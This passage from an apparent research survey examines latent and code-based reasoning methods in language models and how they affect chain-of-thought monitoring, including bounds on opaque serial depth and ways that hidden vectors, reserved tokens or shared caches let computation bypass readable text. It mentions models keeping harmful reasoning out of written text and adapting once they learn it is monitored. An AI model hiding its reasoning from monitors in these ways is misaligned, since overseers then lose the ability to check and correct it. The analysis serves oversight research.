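| 3 | (4, 3) | 1.45 |

The nearest entry is (4, 3), so the system passes on its index, 3. Later steps look up index 3 and get (4, 3), not the original vector. If another passage produces (4.6, 3.5), it also gets index 3, and the difference between the two passages is lost. *SoftVQ-VAE* (2025), a paper on compressing images, gives this loss as one reason such codes often capture meaning poorly.

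A second network, the decoder, learns to rebuild the original text from the codebook entries. The encoder, codebook and decoder together form a vector-quantised variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE. Choosing the nearest entry provides no useful gradient, because a small change in the encoder's vector usually leaves the index unchanged. Training therefore passes the decoder's gradient straight to the encoder, as if the choice had not happened. Two more loss terms pull the chosen entry and the encoder's vector towards each other, so (4, 3) would move slightly towards (3.1, 2.2).

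Training rewards codes that help the decoder rebuild text, whether or not a person can understand them. The numbering is also arbitrary, so swapping the labels 1 and 3 everywhere would not change the system's behavior.

### Where the codes come from

In *Token Assorted*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) apply vector quantisation to written solutions. For mathematics, they train a VQ-VAE that replaces every 16 text tokens with one of 1,024 codes. They convert the beginning of each training solution into codes and leave the rest as text. The length of the converted part varies at random, up to 256 tokens, so the language model can learn the new codes in a single training stage, without a curriculum like Coconut's. When the model answers a question, it writes a few codes and then continues in words. The three lines of the pens solution come to about 16 tokens, so one code could replace them.

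In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) present Discrete Latent Reasoning, a method that renders a written solution as an image. The image passes through the encoder of DeepSeek-OCR2, a model that reads text from images. Such encoders can represent a page of text with relatively few vectors. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which can hold a solution of up to 2,048 tokens, becomes 256 vectors, and quantisation replaces each vector with one of 10,000 codes. A decoder learns to turn the codes back into the text.

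The language model then learns to write all of its reasoning in codes and only the answer in words. Reinforcement learning with GRPO follows. For part of the reward, the decoder translates the model's codes into text, and a separate, frozen language model receives the question and this text. If the frozen model answers correctly, the reward includes a bonus one quarter the size of the reward for a correct answer.

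Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, use no quantisation. Their method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, adds 64 reserved tokens to the vocabulary, labelled with letters, and gives them random embeddings. The model writes up to 128 of these tokens before it responds. To make them useful, Ramji and colleagues run a two-part warm-up three times:

1. The model trains on the question, a written solution, a series of reserved tokens and the answer. The reserved tokens can attend to the written solution, but the answer can't, so anything it gets from the solution has to come through the positions of the reserved tokens.
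2. The written solution disappears. The model generates reserved tokens from the question alone and trains on them together with the answer.

GRPO then favours sequences that lead to good responses, which another language model scores from 0 to 10.

The bottleneck in the first part consists of vectors, not symbols. In the first round, Ramji and colleagues pick the reserved tokens at random, so the hidden states at those positions carry the information about the solution, and the choice of tokens carries none. Later rounds and GRPO train the model to choose the tokens itself, but nothing in the training ties a particular token to a particular idea.

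### How well models reason with them

| System and model | Test | Written reasoning | With codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Assorted, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 80.1%, 210 tokens | 84.1%, 194 tokens |
| Token Assorted, Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 32.9%, 624 tokens | 37.2%, 572 tokens |
| Abstract Chain-of-Thought, Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 92.6%, 1,671 tokens | 90.8%, 144 tokens |
| Abstract Chain-of-Thought, Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51.5%, 1,382 tokens | 50.5%, 174 tokens |
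| Discrete Latent Reasoning, Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 83.1%, 120 tokens | 62.2%, 6.5 codes |
| Discrete Latent Reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B | MATH-500 | 69.4%, 311 tokens | 54.0%, 29.5 codes |

For the first two systems the counts include the response as well as the reasoning. For Discrete Latent Reasoning they cover the reasoning only.

Token Assorted improves accuracy, but most of its reasoning is still in words. Su and colleagues report that its reasoning is 17% shorter on average. When they replaced all of the written reasoning with codes, the 8B model's average score on seven math tests fell to 15.0%, from 37.9% with the usual mixture. They suspect that the remaining text helps the model interpret the codes. Their largest headline gain, 13.3 points on 30 questions from China's college entrance exam, amounts to four more correct answers. On ProsQA, codes raised GPT-2's score from 77.5% to 96.2%,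 but most of that gain may come from removing text during training, since Hao and colleagues' control without vectors did almost as well.

Abstract Chain-of-Thought comes close to written reasoning with far fewer tokens, though the reserved tokens may not fully explain this result. Ramji and colleagues also tested stepwise internalisation, which gradually deletes the written steps during training without replacing them. It scored 88.6% on MATH-500 with 169 tokens. Their own method scored 88.0% with 173 tokens after the warm-up and reached 90.8% only after reinforcement learning, which the other method did not receive. The size of the reserved vocabulary does matter, since results on all three main benchmarks improved as it grew from one token, then levelled off or declined.

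On AIME 2025, the abstract model produced an average of 3,438 tokens per problem. At most 128 of those can be reserved tokens, so more than 3,300 were in the response itself, where the model probably did much of its reasoning in ordinary text.

Discrete Latent Reasoning gives up a lot of accuracy in return for very short reasoning. Chang and colleagues stress that it beats methods that reason in continuous vectors, but the evidence is thin because they compare it with low scores for those methods. With Llama-3.2-1B, they report 43.4% on GSM8K for their own method and 13.3% for CODI, a number they took from an earlier paper. Shen and colleagues, who developed CODI, reported 55.6% with a model of that size.

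### Learning what a code means

A person could read the codes with a dictionary that gives the meaning of each code, or with a decoder that translates a whole sequence. None of the three systems comes with a dictionary.

Su and colleagues acknowledge that opaque codes may raise safety concerns and offer their VQ-VAE decoder as the remedy. This decoder receives both the question and the code. A code chosen from 1,024 carries 10 bits, while 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry up to 266, so the decoder has to fill in the rest from the question and from what it learned from similar solutions. The same code can therefore produce different text for different questions.

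One example asks how many days Mark must save to buy a bike. The model writes latent code 123 and then continues in words with "need to calculate how much more money he needs". The code probably stands for a stock opening such as "To find out how many days Mark needs to save, we". Code 123 might also mark an opening in a question about someone else's apples, but it could hardly stand for the same words there. All the arithmetic in this example is in the text.

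To explain why codes help, Su and colleagues compared attention weights on two questions. The model trained with codes attended more strongly to numbers and to words such as "earns" than the model trained on text alone. This may help explain its accuracy, but the comparison covers only the words of the question, so it does not show what any code stands for.

Abstract Chain-of-Thought has no decoder, and the evidence about its tokens is statistical. During reinforcement learning, the tokens' frequencies came to follow a power law, in which a few tokens are very common and most are rare, as with words in natural language. Ramji and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned meaningful concepts and reuses them. But token F, by far the most common, could be just as frequent if the model used it as padding.

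Their intervention tests are more informative. Shuffling the reserved tokens lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%, and cutting the sequence to 32 tokens lowered it to 84.6%. The response therefore depends on which tokens the model writes and in what order, although nobody can read them.

A geometry problem in the same paper shows what a reader loses when a model doesn't reason in words. It asks for the altitude from A to side b in a triangle ABC with sides a = 13, b = 14 and c = 15. In the usual notation, A lies on side b, so the question makes no sense. The model that reasons in words writes that this is a problem, interprets the question as referring to side BC, and includes this interpretation in its response. The abstract model writes its reserved tokens and then gives the same answer, 12, for "side BC (length 14)". It relabels the triangle without mentioning the change, and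 a reader can't tell from its tokens whether it detected the problem.

The tokens may not have a fixed meaning either. Tokens C and BA appear in the model's reasoning both when it counts the five-digit numbers that meet a condition and when it drafts a script for someone whose colleague keeps interrupting. They might stand for something general enough to fit both tasks, or their meaning might depend on the tokens around them. Ramji and colleagues leave this analysis to future work.

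Chang and colleagues make the strongest claim, that their codes are interpretable, and they have the best evidence. Their decoder receives only the codes, not the question. In one example, two people share 9 pizzas of 10 slices each, and the decoder produces "10 * 9 = 90" and "90 / 2 = 45". Those numbers almost certainly came from the codes. But the decoder gets other details wrong. It ends with 45 people at a party instead of 45 slices, and elsewhere it turns Eliza into Ethan and meters into miles.

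One example is harder to dismiss than the slips Chang and colleagues consider harmless. A lemon tree costs $90 to plant and $3 a year to maintain, and it grows 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each. The question is how many years it takes to start earning money. The decoded reasoning multiplies 90 by 1.5 to get 135, then multiplies 135 by 12. The model's answer is 1, which is correct but doesn't follow from those steps. Chang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to decoder noise, but in the pizza example they treat the decoded steps as evidence of what the model computed. If a match supports the claim and a mismatch only counts against the decoder, examples like these can't show that the claim is wrong.

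The bonus for decodable reasoning doesn't guarantee that the decoded text reports the reasoning faithfully, because the frozen model that checks the text also sees the question and may sometimes reach the right answer without the text. Removing the bonus lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on GSM8K from 63.3% to 59.6%, which shows that the bonus helps the model solve problems but doesn't measure the decoder's faithfulness. During this stage, the language model changes while the codebook and decoder stay fixed, and the bonus is the only part of the reward that encourages the model to keep using codes the way the decoder reads them.

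The examples also do not show that a code keeps one meaning. Each vector the encoder computes depends on the preceding text, and the decoder reads the sequence as a whole. Researchers could test this directly by collecting many solutions that contain the same code and checking whether the decoded passages have something in common. They could also replace one code with another and see whether the decoded text and the answer change together. Chang and colleagues' case studies include neither test.

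### What discreteness gives by itself

An auditor can log a code exactly without knowing what it means. A sequence of 6.5 codes from a list of 10,000 takes about 86 bits, and copying it introduces no rounding error. In all three systems, the language model processes the codes as ordinary tokens, so the log determines the state from which the model continues, as it does with written CoT.

Exact records also let researchers count and compare codes. Ramji and colleagues could see token F diverge from the others during training. An auditor could check whether two runs used the same codes, or look for a code that appears mainly before a certain kind of answer. Such a pattern would be a first clue to the code's meaning, but would still need testing.

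Discrete codes also suit ordinary training, because the model can learn from complete sequences by next-token prediction and GRPO works as it does with text. Reinforcement learning raised the GSM8K score of Chang and colleagues' 4B vision-language model from 48.0% to 63.3%. Quantisation can also help with error correction, since a slightly altered vector usually has the same nearest codebook entry. It is less clear whether an unreadable code should count as a break in hidden computation, because opaque serial depth depends on which intermediate states count as interpretable.

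People can read "84" because they share a convention for numerals, and the model learned to use the numeral from text that follows this convention. A code such as "#417" is also discrete, but it has no such convention, so people have to establish its meaning from how the model uses it.

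## How much hidden computation a checkpoint can limit

Even if people can read "84", they need a reason to expect a model to write it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and safety organisations, gives two possible reasons. A model may be unable to complete the task without writing its reasoning, or it may only tend to write it because it learned to reason in text and nothing has trained the habit away.

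A tendency is fragile because a length penalty could remove it, as could the model learning that someone monitors its text. Necessity lasts as long as the model can't do the task without writing. Many models can answer the pens problem in one forward pass, so a model that writes "84" is probably showing a tendency. A calculation with 300 steps, each depending on the one before, would be a better test of necessity.

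The argument for necessity is that an ordinary transformer can pass information from its top layer back to its bottom layer only as a written token, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to go through the text. Korbak and colleagues add that people can understand this text by default, because pretraining on human writing teaches a model to use words as people do. They call the combination the externalized reasoning property. They acknowledge that it has limits, since a model could write the harmless part of its reasoning and keep the rest in its hidden states, and some harmful actions need little reasoning.

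Coconut and its successors add a second path for information to return from a model's top layers to its bottom layers, without being written as words. Korbak and colleagues list such architectures among the threats to monitoring, and ask whether hybrids could preserve some of monitoring's benefit. The answer depends on how much a model can compute between readable checkpoints.

### Circuit depth

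Counting layers is a crude way to measure hidden computation because "layer" has no fixed definition. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead uses circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory. A circuit breaks a calculation into gates, each performing a simple operation on one or two numbers. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

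Operations that can run in parallel don't add depth. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three levels, since the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair. The pens problem has fewer operations but the same depth, because the subtraction uses the product and the division uses the difference.

The depth of a function f is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it:

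depth(f) = min over circuits C for f of (longest path in C).

Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the circuit's size to a polynomial in the number of model parameters. Without this limit, any function would count as shallow, because the circuit could be a huge table of every possible input and its output.

Most of a transformer's depth comes from sums. To compute one output from 1,152 inputs, a layer multiplies each input by a weight, which takes one level, and adds the products in a tree of 11 levels. Attention also sums over the context, so depth grows with the logarithm of the context length.

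Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth, by this measure, between nodes of the computation that are marked as interpretable. In ordinary written CoT, every token counts as interpretable, so the opaque serial depth of a long answer is that of a single forward pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum context lengths.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
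|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

For the smallest model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T gates, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the context adds only 8 gates. One step of reasoning in the everyday sense may take many gates. These numbers are also only upper bounds, because finding the shallowest circuit for a neural network is generally intractable.

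Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that computes such bounds automatically, though it overestimates the Gemma figures by about 28%. The program gave a bound of 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B and 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with a similar number of active parameters. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its parameters for each token. They suggest that such models probably have lower depth, but some of the difference arises because their test model had 28 layers instead of 48 and a context of only 512 tokens.

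The results for other architectures show the effect of giving hidden information new ways to move. Here L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the size of the hidden state and T_cot the number of latent steps.

| Architecture | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Transformer with written CoT | L (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D |
| Continuous latent reasoning, if nobody can read the vectors | L × T_cot (log T + log D) |
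| Persistent memory that nobody can read | No bound in terms of L, T and D |
| Text diffusion, if the intermediate tokens are readable | One forward pass |

In a transformer with L layers, a path of computation moves up a layer whenever it moves to a later position, so it can make at most L moves. A recurrent network can also pass a state to the next position within the same layer, which allows up to T extra moves over T steps. Latent reasoning lets the path return to the first layer and go through all L layers again at every step. With 26 layers and 1,000 steps, the recurrent network allows 1,026 moves and latent reasoning allows 26,000.

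### Deciding which states are readable

These results depend on which nodes someone marks as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose two ways to decide. One is to test whether people, or a model standing in for them, can use the node's contents to answer questions about the computation. The other is to look at what training optimised the node to do.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the second approach into a set of rules. Most of them work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They call a node natural-language-rooted if it meets these conditions:

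1. The node starts out producing samples of media that people understand, such as text, code or images, because pretraining taught the model to imitate them. A model that learned to predict human writing has good reason to give words their usual meanings.
2. Developers do not expand the set of possible outputs. A vector or a newly reserved token has no meaning from human writing to begin with. Markers with an obvious function, such as one that ends the text, are allowed.
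3. Developers do not change the model so that it treats its tokens as another kind of data. Otherwise a system could encode its hidden states as long passages of English, decode them at the next step, and appear to reason in words while really passing vectors.
4. Training sends no gradient back through the token from later steps. Such a gradient would adjust the output in small ways to suit the next layer, with no regard for what people take it to mean. Reinforcement learning also changes what a model writes, but it searches mostly among texts that descend from pretraining.

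Sheffield and colleagues think the fourth condition follows from the others, but they state it separately because it matters in practice. Their measure, NLS depth, is the length of the longest path that avoids all natural-language-rooted nodes. The conditions permit prompting, distillation and ordinary reinforcement learning, even with heavy penalties on length. A developer can therefore calculate the NLS depth from the architecture and training plan before training begins.

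DyLaR feeds averages of token embeddings back into the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would treat such an average as interpretable, because it consists of ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because pretraining didn't include such inputs. DyLaR's measured depth could be one pass or several hundred, depending on which definition is used.

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) faced the same choice with a real model: whether to treat its intermediate states as opaque or interpretable. DiffusionGemma, from Google DeepMind, fills a block of text with provisional tokens and revises them all together over up to 48 rounds. Between rounds it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, an average of embeddings weighted by the model's probabilities. Its depth bound is 608,016 if these intermediate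 states are opaque and 23,571 if they are interpretable, compared with 21,235 for the corresponding conventional model, Gemma 4 26B A4B. The 608,016 figure assumes all 48 rounds, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16.

Engels and colleagues tested the assumption by limiting each average to its eight most probable tokens, or to tokens with a probability of at least 3%. The model did as well on their benchmarks as before. They then examined the tokens in responses to 800 user prompts. Most tokens that met the 3% threshold were predictions of the word that would end up in that position or a nearby one. The top-eight lists contained many tokens that the researchers couldn't interpret, often because the model had already given its first choice a high probability and the other seven were arbitrary.

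This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma's intermediate states are readable, but Sheffield and colleagues still classify the model as deep. They classify models by how developers build and train them, and they doubt that such interpretability work can fully replace written reasoning in larger models. Engels and colleagues warn that a different design, or a large amount of reinforcement learning, could make such states more opaque. Testing a finished model can correct an overly pessimistic classification, but researchers have to repeat the test for each new model. The same test would suit DyLaR and HRPO, since researchers could cut their averages down to a few tokens.

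### Ten blocks of latent steps

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the size of the hidden state and S the context length. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The logarithms come from the large sums within each layer.

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, a hidden size of 1,152 and a maximum context of 32,768 tokens. The first logarithm rounds up to 11 and the second is exactly 15, so the depth is about 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 26 × 76 = 1,976. A detailed calculation for this model in an earlier version of the paper, on Redwood Research's blog, gives 1,954. The close match is partly luck, because the formula assumes that every layer attends to the full context, and 22 of Gemma's 26 layers attend to only 512 tokens.

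Both results are less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 4,490 for the same model. Redwood's gates can perform any operation on two 32-bit values, so one gate can do several small operations at once or handle two 16-bit numbers packed together. Its calculation also runs some of the normalisation in parallel with other work. Depths can therefore be compared only when they are calculated with the same method. For models with secret architectures, Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

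Suppose a developer turned this model into a hybrid that solves a problem in ten blocks. In each block, the hybrid takes eight latent steps, feeding back its top hidden state as Coconut does, and then writes a checkpoint. The depths below are multiples of 1,976, not published results.

| Arrangement | Passes on the longest opaque path | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Written CoT only | 1 | 1,976 |
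| Ten blocks, with every checkpoint a bottleneck | 8 | 15,800 |
| Ten blocks, with earlier latent states still available | 80 | 158,000 |

Including the final pass that turns a vector into text would make the last two rows 9 and 81 passes.

Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with written CoT whose NLS depth exceeds 17,000. The hybrid with bottlenecks would come close to that depth with only a billion parameters, and the hybrid without them would reach about nine times that depth. Redwood Research estimates that the depth of ordinary transformers will grow about 22% a year if current trends continue. At that rate, an eightfold increase would take about ten years, so even the bottleneck version is a large change.

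### Why the depth adds up

In the third arrangement, the model writes as many checkpoints as in the second, but they don't lower the bound, because each latent vector enters the model as an input to the first layer, at its own position. Although the eighth vector took eight passes to compute, the first layer can use it, and the KV cache stores what that layer computes from it.

Suppose the model now writes "84" and processes that token. Its first layer can attend to the cached data from the eighth vector as well as to the text. The pass therefore begins with information already eight passes deep and ends with a hidden state nine passes deep, which becomes the first latent vector of the second block. The path is 16 passes long by the end of that block and 80 after ten blocks. The hidden computation never has to go through the written "84".

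If the checkpoint is a bottleneck, the next pass can use only the question and the written text. Both are readable, so the count of latent steps restarts at zero. A model that ignores the "84" and starts over from the question has only eight latent steps to redo the work.

A bottleneck therefore preserves Korbak and colleagues' argument in a weaker form. With ordinary written CoT, a model has to write something useful if the task needs more serial computation than one pass allows. With a bottleneck every eight latent steps, that threshold is about eight times as high. The longest run of latent steps sets the threshold, so a model that usually writes after three steps but once runs for 40 can do 40 passes of serial computation before writing. Hybrids that use a learned switch or entropy to decide when to write have no fixed bound unless their consecutive latent steps are capped.

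A looped transformer can add depth without that depth accumulating across tokens in this way. If the 26-layer model ran its whole stack four times before each token, its depth would be 4 × 1,976 = 7,904, whether it wrote ten tokens or ten thousand. The unrolled loop acts like a stack of 104 layers. On each pass, the model attends to what earlier positions computed on the same pass, so hidden information can move to later layers and later positions, but only the chosen token returns to the first of those 104 layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), an essay on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, makes this point in arguing that looped transformers are not the most worrying form of hidden reasoning.

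The bound fails if the loop shares its cache across turns. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) describes such a scheme from Geiping and colleagues' paper on recurrent depth. Suppose the model runs ten turns per token but has only five cache slots, so the sixth turn overwrites the slot of the first. The first turn on the next token then reads what the sixth turn computed for the previous token, which moves hidden information from a later turn back to an earlier one. Each token can add about five turns to the path of hidden computation in this way, so 100 tokens allow a path of about 500 turns, even if all the text is filler. Sheffield and colleagues accept the point and count the depth of such models as growing with the number of tokens.

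### Depth in the published designs

The same reasoning applies to the hybrids and codes of the previous sections. Sheffield and colleagues classify the full-bandwidth transformer and Abstract Chain-of-Thought themselves. In the other rows, we apply their rules to one design of each remaining type.

| Design | When it writes text | Longest opaque path |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | When a learned gate selects a token | One pass for each latent step in the whole solution |
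| DyLaR | When entropy is low | One pass for each latent step, or about one pass in total if averages of embeddings count as readable |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | At every step, with a vector alongside | One pass for each token |
| INTACT | After 16 latent vectors | About five passes of the language model and four of the encoder |
| HybridAgent | Between latent thoughts, over several turns | Grows with the latent thoughts that it keeps from turn to turn |
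| Abstract Chain-of-Thought | After up to 128 reserved tokens | Up to about 128 passes |

The amount of visible text is a poor guide to the depth of hidden computation, as VITAL and the full-bandwidth transformer show. VITAL omits most of its reasoning from the text. The full-bandwidth transformer omits none, but it has the greater depth on a long answer because its hidden stream continues through every word. At 1,000 tokens, a model with the dimensions in the example would have an NLS depth of almost two million. The words may still count as natural-language-rooted, but information can bypass them through the hidden stream.

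INTACT has the most favourable result of the true hybrids. Its text is not a bottleneck, but the encoder finishes its four rounds before the model writes its first word. After that, text is the only new information that reaches the bottom of the stack. A hybrid can therefore keep its latent states and still have a fixed depth, as long as it stops making new ones.

Whether the reserved tokens in Abstract Chain-of-Thought interrupt hidden computation depends on the definition used. Sheffield and colleagues count each reserved token as another opaque step because it has no meaning from pretraining. They also discuss an alternative rule under which any output of a few bits would break the opaque path, regardless of its meaning. Under that rule, reserved tokens would break the path as English does, but Coconut's vectors would not. The rule would be easier to state formally, but a single pass could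 get around it by keeping its official output small while storing thousands of hidden bits in a cache for later passes. Any rule that prohibited this would still have to allow ordinary caching.

### How much of the depth models use

Depth sets an upper limit on hidden computation, and models can fall well short of it. In a toy experiment, a researcher gave small models sequences of words such as "two" and "double", with two tasks to do at once. The visible task was to add up the letters in the words, modulo 5, and the models could write every intermediate total. The hidden task was to carry out the operations the words stood for, also modulo 5, and write only the final value. Training began with one operation and moved to longer sequences as the models mastered shorter ones.

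A four-layer Mamba model did worse than a four-layer transformer on the hidden task. The researcher had expected it to do better because Mamba carries a state from each position to the next, which seemed ideal for keeping a hidden running total. But Mamba's recurrence updates each component of the state separately, so the component for "2" can't pass its value to the component for "4" when the next word is "double". When the researcher let the components interact, the model solved the task. Removing the nonlinear function after this step helped slightly.

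Sheffield and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Mamba from theory. Its recurrence has an equivalent parallel form that adds only logarithmic overhead, so its NLS depth is moderately higher than a transformer's and does not grow in proportion to the number of tokens. An architecture that passes a state from token to token therefore can't necessarily do long hidden reasoning.

In the same experiment, transformers needed about three more layers for each additional hidden operation, although in principle one should have been enough. Longer training might have narrowed the gap. The task also doesn't require a long chain, because operations can be combined. Doubling a number and then adding two is the same as applying the single rule 2x + 2, so a model could merge rules in pairs and reduce eight operations to one in three rounds. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of what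 small models learned to do than of what their depth permits.

The full-bandwidth transformer shows a similar gap between capacity and use. Over a solution of 420 tokens, its hidden stream allows a path of about 420 passes. Yet Wang and colleagues got almost the same predictions when they reconstructed the cache in three passes, which carry information through the feedback over just two positions. On the four solutions they tested, the long hidden chain seems to have added little to what the text and the last few states already contained. More training could make the chain contribute more, which the bound allows.

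### What a depth bound leaves out

NLS depth sometimes gives too much weight to serial work that has nothing to do with reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, runs two long normalisation procedures in each of its 61 layers, and each procedure adds about 100 to the path, for a total of about 12,200. But each procedure takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't carry out a hidden plan. Redwood Research treats the result as a flaw in the definition. A developer could justify leaving out such steps by showing how little computation they involve, or a better measure could weight each path by how much computation it contains.

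Depth also doesn't measure how much a model computes in parallel. A group of models that exchanged vectors could do far more hidden computation than one model with the same depth, so Redwood Research suggests also tracking the total computation in any system whose parts communicate without readable text. Within a single block of latent steps, eight passes likewise limit how long a chain of reasoning can be, but not how many alternatives the model considers at once.

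The most important property that NLS depth omits is legibility. If a model's written reasoning becomes garbled during training, its NLS depth stays the same, because the tokens still descend from pretraining. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a rule requiring clear English would be impossible to apply before training and might encourage developers to train the text to look clean, which could make it less honest. NLS depth also stays the same when training folds several written steps into one pass, as stepwise internalisation does, even though less of the reasoning then appears in the text. A low depth means that a long calculation has to go through tokens, but separate tests are needed to check whether those tokens represent the reasoning truthfully.

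Brown-Cohen and colleagues also point out that being able to read a state doesn't mean knowing how the model arrived at it. If a diffusion model's draft changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7", a reader can see that the model revised its guess but not why. Human-style written reasoning usually includes the reason along with the result. When a hybrid writes only "84" and "65", a reader has to infer the reason. This is easy when the question mentions 19 pens, but much harder when eight latent steps could have done many different things.

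## What a written checkpoint adds: verification, tool calls and error correction

Auditors want written checkpoints because these can limit hidden computation, but developers keep text in their hybrids mainly because they expect it to improve the model. Written text lets a model check its work, pass exact values to a tool and stop small errors from growing. Researchers have tested the effect on error growth most directly, while claims about checking and tool use go further than the evidence supports.

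### Exploring in vectors, checking in text

In *LaTER*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the model take all its latent steps first, a few dozen of them, and then write ordinary CoT. They describe the latent steps as exploration and the CoT as verification. After each latent step, the system multiplies the top hidden state by a fixed matrix to convert it into the form of an input embedding, and uses the result as the next input. The matrix comes from the model's own input and output layers, so the basic method needs no training.

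The system decides when to start writing by checking, at each latent step, which token the model would have written, without feeding that token back. The latent phase ends if this token is an end marker or if the entropy of the prediction exceeds 7. With natural logarithms, 7 is the entropy of an even split among about 1,100 tokens. DyLaR, by contrast, keeps reasoning in vectors when the model is uncertain. Li and colleagues chose these two signals because entropy tended to rise during the latent phase and the predicted token often became an end marker late in it. They concede that a single threshold is crude, since the height and timing of the entropy peak varied greatly between problems. A fixed number of latent steps did worse. The best settings, around 50 to 60 steps, scored 63.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 70.0% for the same model using written CoT alone.

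| Qwen3-14B variant | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written CoT | 70.0%, 15,730 tokens | 93.4%, 3,472 tokens | 62.6%, 6,301 tokens |
| LaTER without training | 73.3%, 10,661 tokens | 97.2%, 2,887 tokens | 60.6%, 4,445 tokens |
| Written CoT, fine-tuned on LaTER's data | 73.3%, 12,687 tokens | 94.0%, 3,014 tokens | 61.1%, 5,885 tokens |
| LaTER with training | 80.0%, 10,575 tokens | 96.4%, 2,541 tokens | 63.1%, 3,885 tokens |

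The token counts include the latent steps. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the rise from 70.0% to 73.3% is one more correct answer, and the rise to 80.0% is three. The evidence for the token savings is stronger. Li and colleagues compared the untrained version with written CoT on three models and seven benchmarks, for 21 comparisons in total. The token count fell in 19 of them, while accuracy rose in nine, fell in nine and stayed the same in three. On MATH-500, Qwen3-14B gained 3.8 points, but the other two models lost 2.8 and 4.0.

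Almost all of the reasoning is still in words. Li and colleagues got the best results after about 40 to 50 latent steps, which is less than 0.5% of the 10,661 positions in an average AIME solution. The method saves tokens because the text after the latent phase is about 5,000 tokens shorter.

The training set for the trained version has 69,745 examples. For each one, a stronger model condensed an existing solution into a short plan, then wrote a shortened solution that continued from it. The student model is not given the plan. Instead, it takes about one latent step for every two tokens of the plan, 41 on average, and learns to write the shortened solution. As in Coconut, the latent steps have no target of their own and are trained only through the text that follows. An extra loss teaches the model when to stop. The student also learns to match the predictions of a copy that is given the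 plan, which encourages it to reconstruct the plan in its latent steps.

This training has little to do with checking. Li and colleagues warned the stronger model that its plan might be wrong, but told it to follow the plan and finish efficiently without starting over. The student therefore learns from solutions that carry out a plan rather than test it.

No ablation isolates the written stage. The ablation in the third row of the table removes the latent stage and keeps the training data, so it measures the contribution of the latent vectors, which is two more problems solved on AIME. To measure what the writing adds, Li and colleagues could have made the model answer straight after its latent steps. They could also have tested whether the text builds on the latent vectors by deleting them before the model began to write, or by swapping in vectors from another question. They report that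 accuracy fell when a fixed latent phase ran too long, and they take this as a sign that hard problems need a written phase. But the model wrote out a solution in all of those runs, so the drop may only mean that long latent phases disrupt an untrained model.

The written stage may check very little, as one failure shows. An AIME problem involves counting the ways to fill a Sudoku band of three 3 × 3 blocks. Once two blocks are full, the digits in each row of the third are settled, but each row can still be in any of six orders, which gives 6³ = 216 arrangements. In the LaTER run, the model wrote that the third block was "uniquely determined", missed this factor and answered 66. The same model found the correct answer, 81, with ordinary CoT. Li and colleagues suspect that the latent phase had already settled on a flawed state, but they did not decode that state, and the mistake could equally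 have arisen in the text. The model did not catch the mistake, but a reader could have, because the false claim appears in the text.

### One model with and without text between steps

Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) tested the value of text more directly in *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*. They trained a GPT-2 model to predict a vector for the next sentence of its reasoning, then ran the same model in two ways. In text mode, a decoder turns each predicted vector into a sentence, an encoder turns that sentence into a new vector, and the model continues from the new vector. In continuous mode, the model continues from the predicted vector itself.

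In text mode on the pens problem, the decoder would write "12 × 7 = 84", and the encoder would then encode that text, discarding the predicted vector. Each sentence is therefore a bottleneck, because later steps can use the question and the written text but not the vector. The checkpoints in the hybrids described so far do not restrict information in this way.

Hwang and colleagues compared several kinds of vector. A semantic vector encodes one sentence so that the decoder can reproduce it. A contextual vector encodes the question and the earlier steps so that the decoder can predict the next sentence. The aligned version moves each contextual vector closer to the semantic vector of the sentence that the contextual vector should produce. The mixed version takes semantic vectors as input and predicts contextual ones. Each cell below gives accuracy in text mode, then in continuous mode. CommonsenseQA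 contains multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and Blocksworld requires a sequence of moves that rearranges seven blocks.

| Kind of vector | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | ProsQA | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
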